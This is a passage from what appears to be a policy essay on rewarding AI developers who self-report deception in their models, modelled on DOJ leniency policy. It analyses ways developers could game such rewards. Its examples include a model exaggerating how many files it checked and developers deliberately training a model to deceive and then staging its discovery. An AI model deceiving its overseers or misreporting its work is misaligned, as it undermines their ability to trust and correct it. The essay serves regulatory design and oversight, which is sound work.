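- **A non-prosecution agreement.** The company cooperated and corrected the problem but narrowly missed the disclosure conditions, or there were aggravating circumstances. It may receive 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the usual range of fines and avoid an outside monitor.
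- **A smaller reduction.** Other companies may receive up to 50 percent off, at prosecutors' discretion.

Even a company that avoids prosecution must give up its illegal profits and compensate victims where appropriate. The first company to benefit was Balt, a medical device maker that reported bribes to a doctor at a French hospital. The Department of Justice declined to prosecute on 17 March, after Balt disciplined staff, strengthened its controls and gave up its illegal profits, according to National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026).

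An AI law could apply the same levels to the punitive part of a halt. In the example, a developer that met every condition would stop for three months. One that narrowly missed a condition would stop for between 3.75 and 4.5 months, and others would stop for at least 4.5 months. Partial credit gives a developer that reports a few days late a reason to come forward, whereas the EPA's policy withholds the whole discount from a company that reports late. The range adds uncertainty, since the difference between 3.75 and 4.5 months is worth $375 million. A fixed figure, like the 75 percent that the previous policy offered for near misses, would suit an AI law better.

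Two of the department's conditions would need changing. A disclosure does not count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to report, so the policy would exclude the deception that California requires developers to disclose. A company can still avoid prosecution if a whistleblower reaches the department first, provided the company reports within 120 days of the whistleblower's internal report. That encourages employees to raise problems internally without ruining the company's chance of leniency. But 120 days is longer than the safety minimum in the example, and an AI developer should get a few days at most.

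The policy has less evidence behind it than antitrust leniency. When the department revised an earlier version in 2023, it had published no data on how many investigations began with a voluntary disclosure, according to JD Supra. A case like Balt's shows that the department will keep its promise, but it doesn't show whether the promise caused the company to report.

### Ways to game the reward

A developer could report a series of minor lies by its model to collect rewards, or to look candid while it kept quiet about something serious. The regulator can prevent much of this by making the only reward a reduction in the halt that the reported finding triggers. A model that exaggerated how many files it had checked would trigger no halt, so reporting it would earn nothing. But the regulator would lose some early warnings, because small lies may be the first sign of larger ones.

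A payment could tempt a developer to train a model to deceive and then "discover" the deception. Although the example's $967 million payment would not cover its $1.5 billion halt, a developer could gain more than $900 million by staging the finding in a small model that cost only $10 million a month to halt. Any payment should therefore be smaller than the cost of the halt. This limit would make the payment too small to encourage searches of models that are cheap to halt, even when a finding would interest other developers. Outside testers should also check the training records for signs of staging. Researchers who openly train deceptive models to study them would have to register the models in advance.

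The developer might also choose a friendly tester to confirm the finding or approve the repair. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. A randomly assigned tester who did not know the developer's systems would need time to learn them, which could lengthen the safety minimum.

Delayed disclosure could be the most profitable abuse. Suppose a developer finds deception in March but waits to report it until a training run ends in June, when a halt costs only $100 million a month. Waiting would save it $1.2 billion on a three-month halt, while losing the reduction in punitive penalties would cost it only $300 million. A stricter rule would make the developer discard any training done after the 15-day reporting deadline. That would waste computing power if the later training was harmless, and a developer that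 had already missed the deadline might decide never to report. Partial credit for late reports would reduce that risk.

A shared halt would let a developer use a report against a rival. Suppose a trailing developer loses $100 million a month when it stops and the leader loses $500 million. By reporting deception in its own model, the trailing developer could trigger a three-month halt that costs it $300 million and the leader $1.5 billion. The regulator could prevent this by halting other developers only after outside testers had found the same deception in their models. Anthropic's framework suggests that emergency restrictions lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. Both safeguards take time, and a rival's model with the same fault could remain in use meanwhile.
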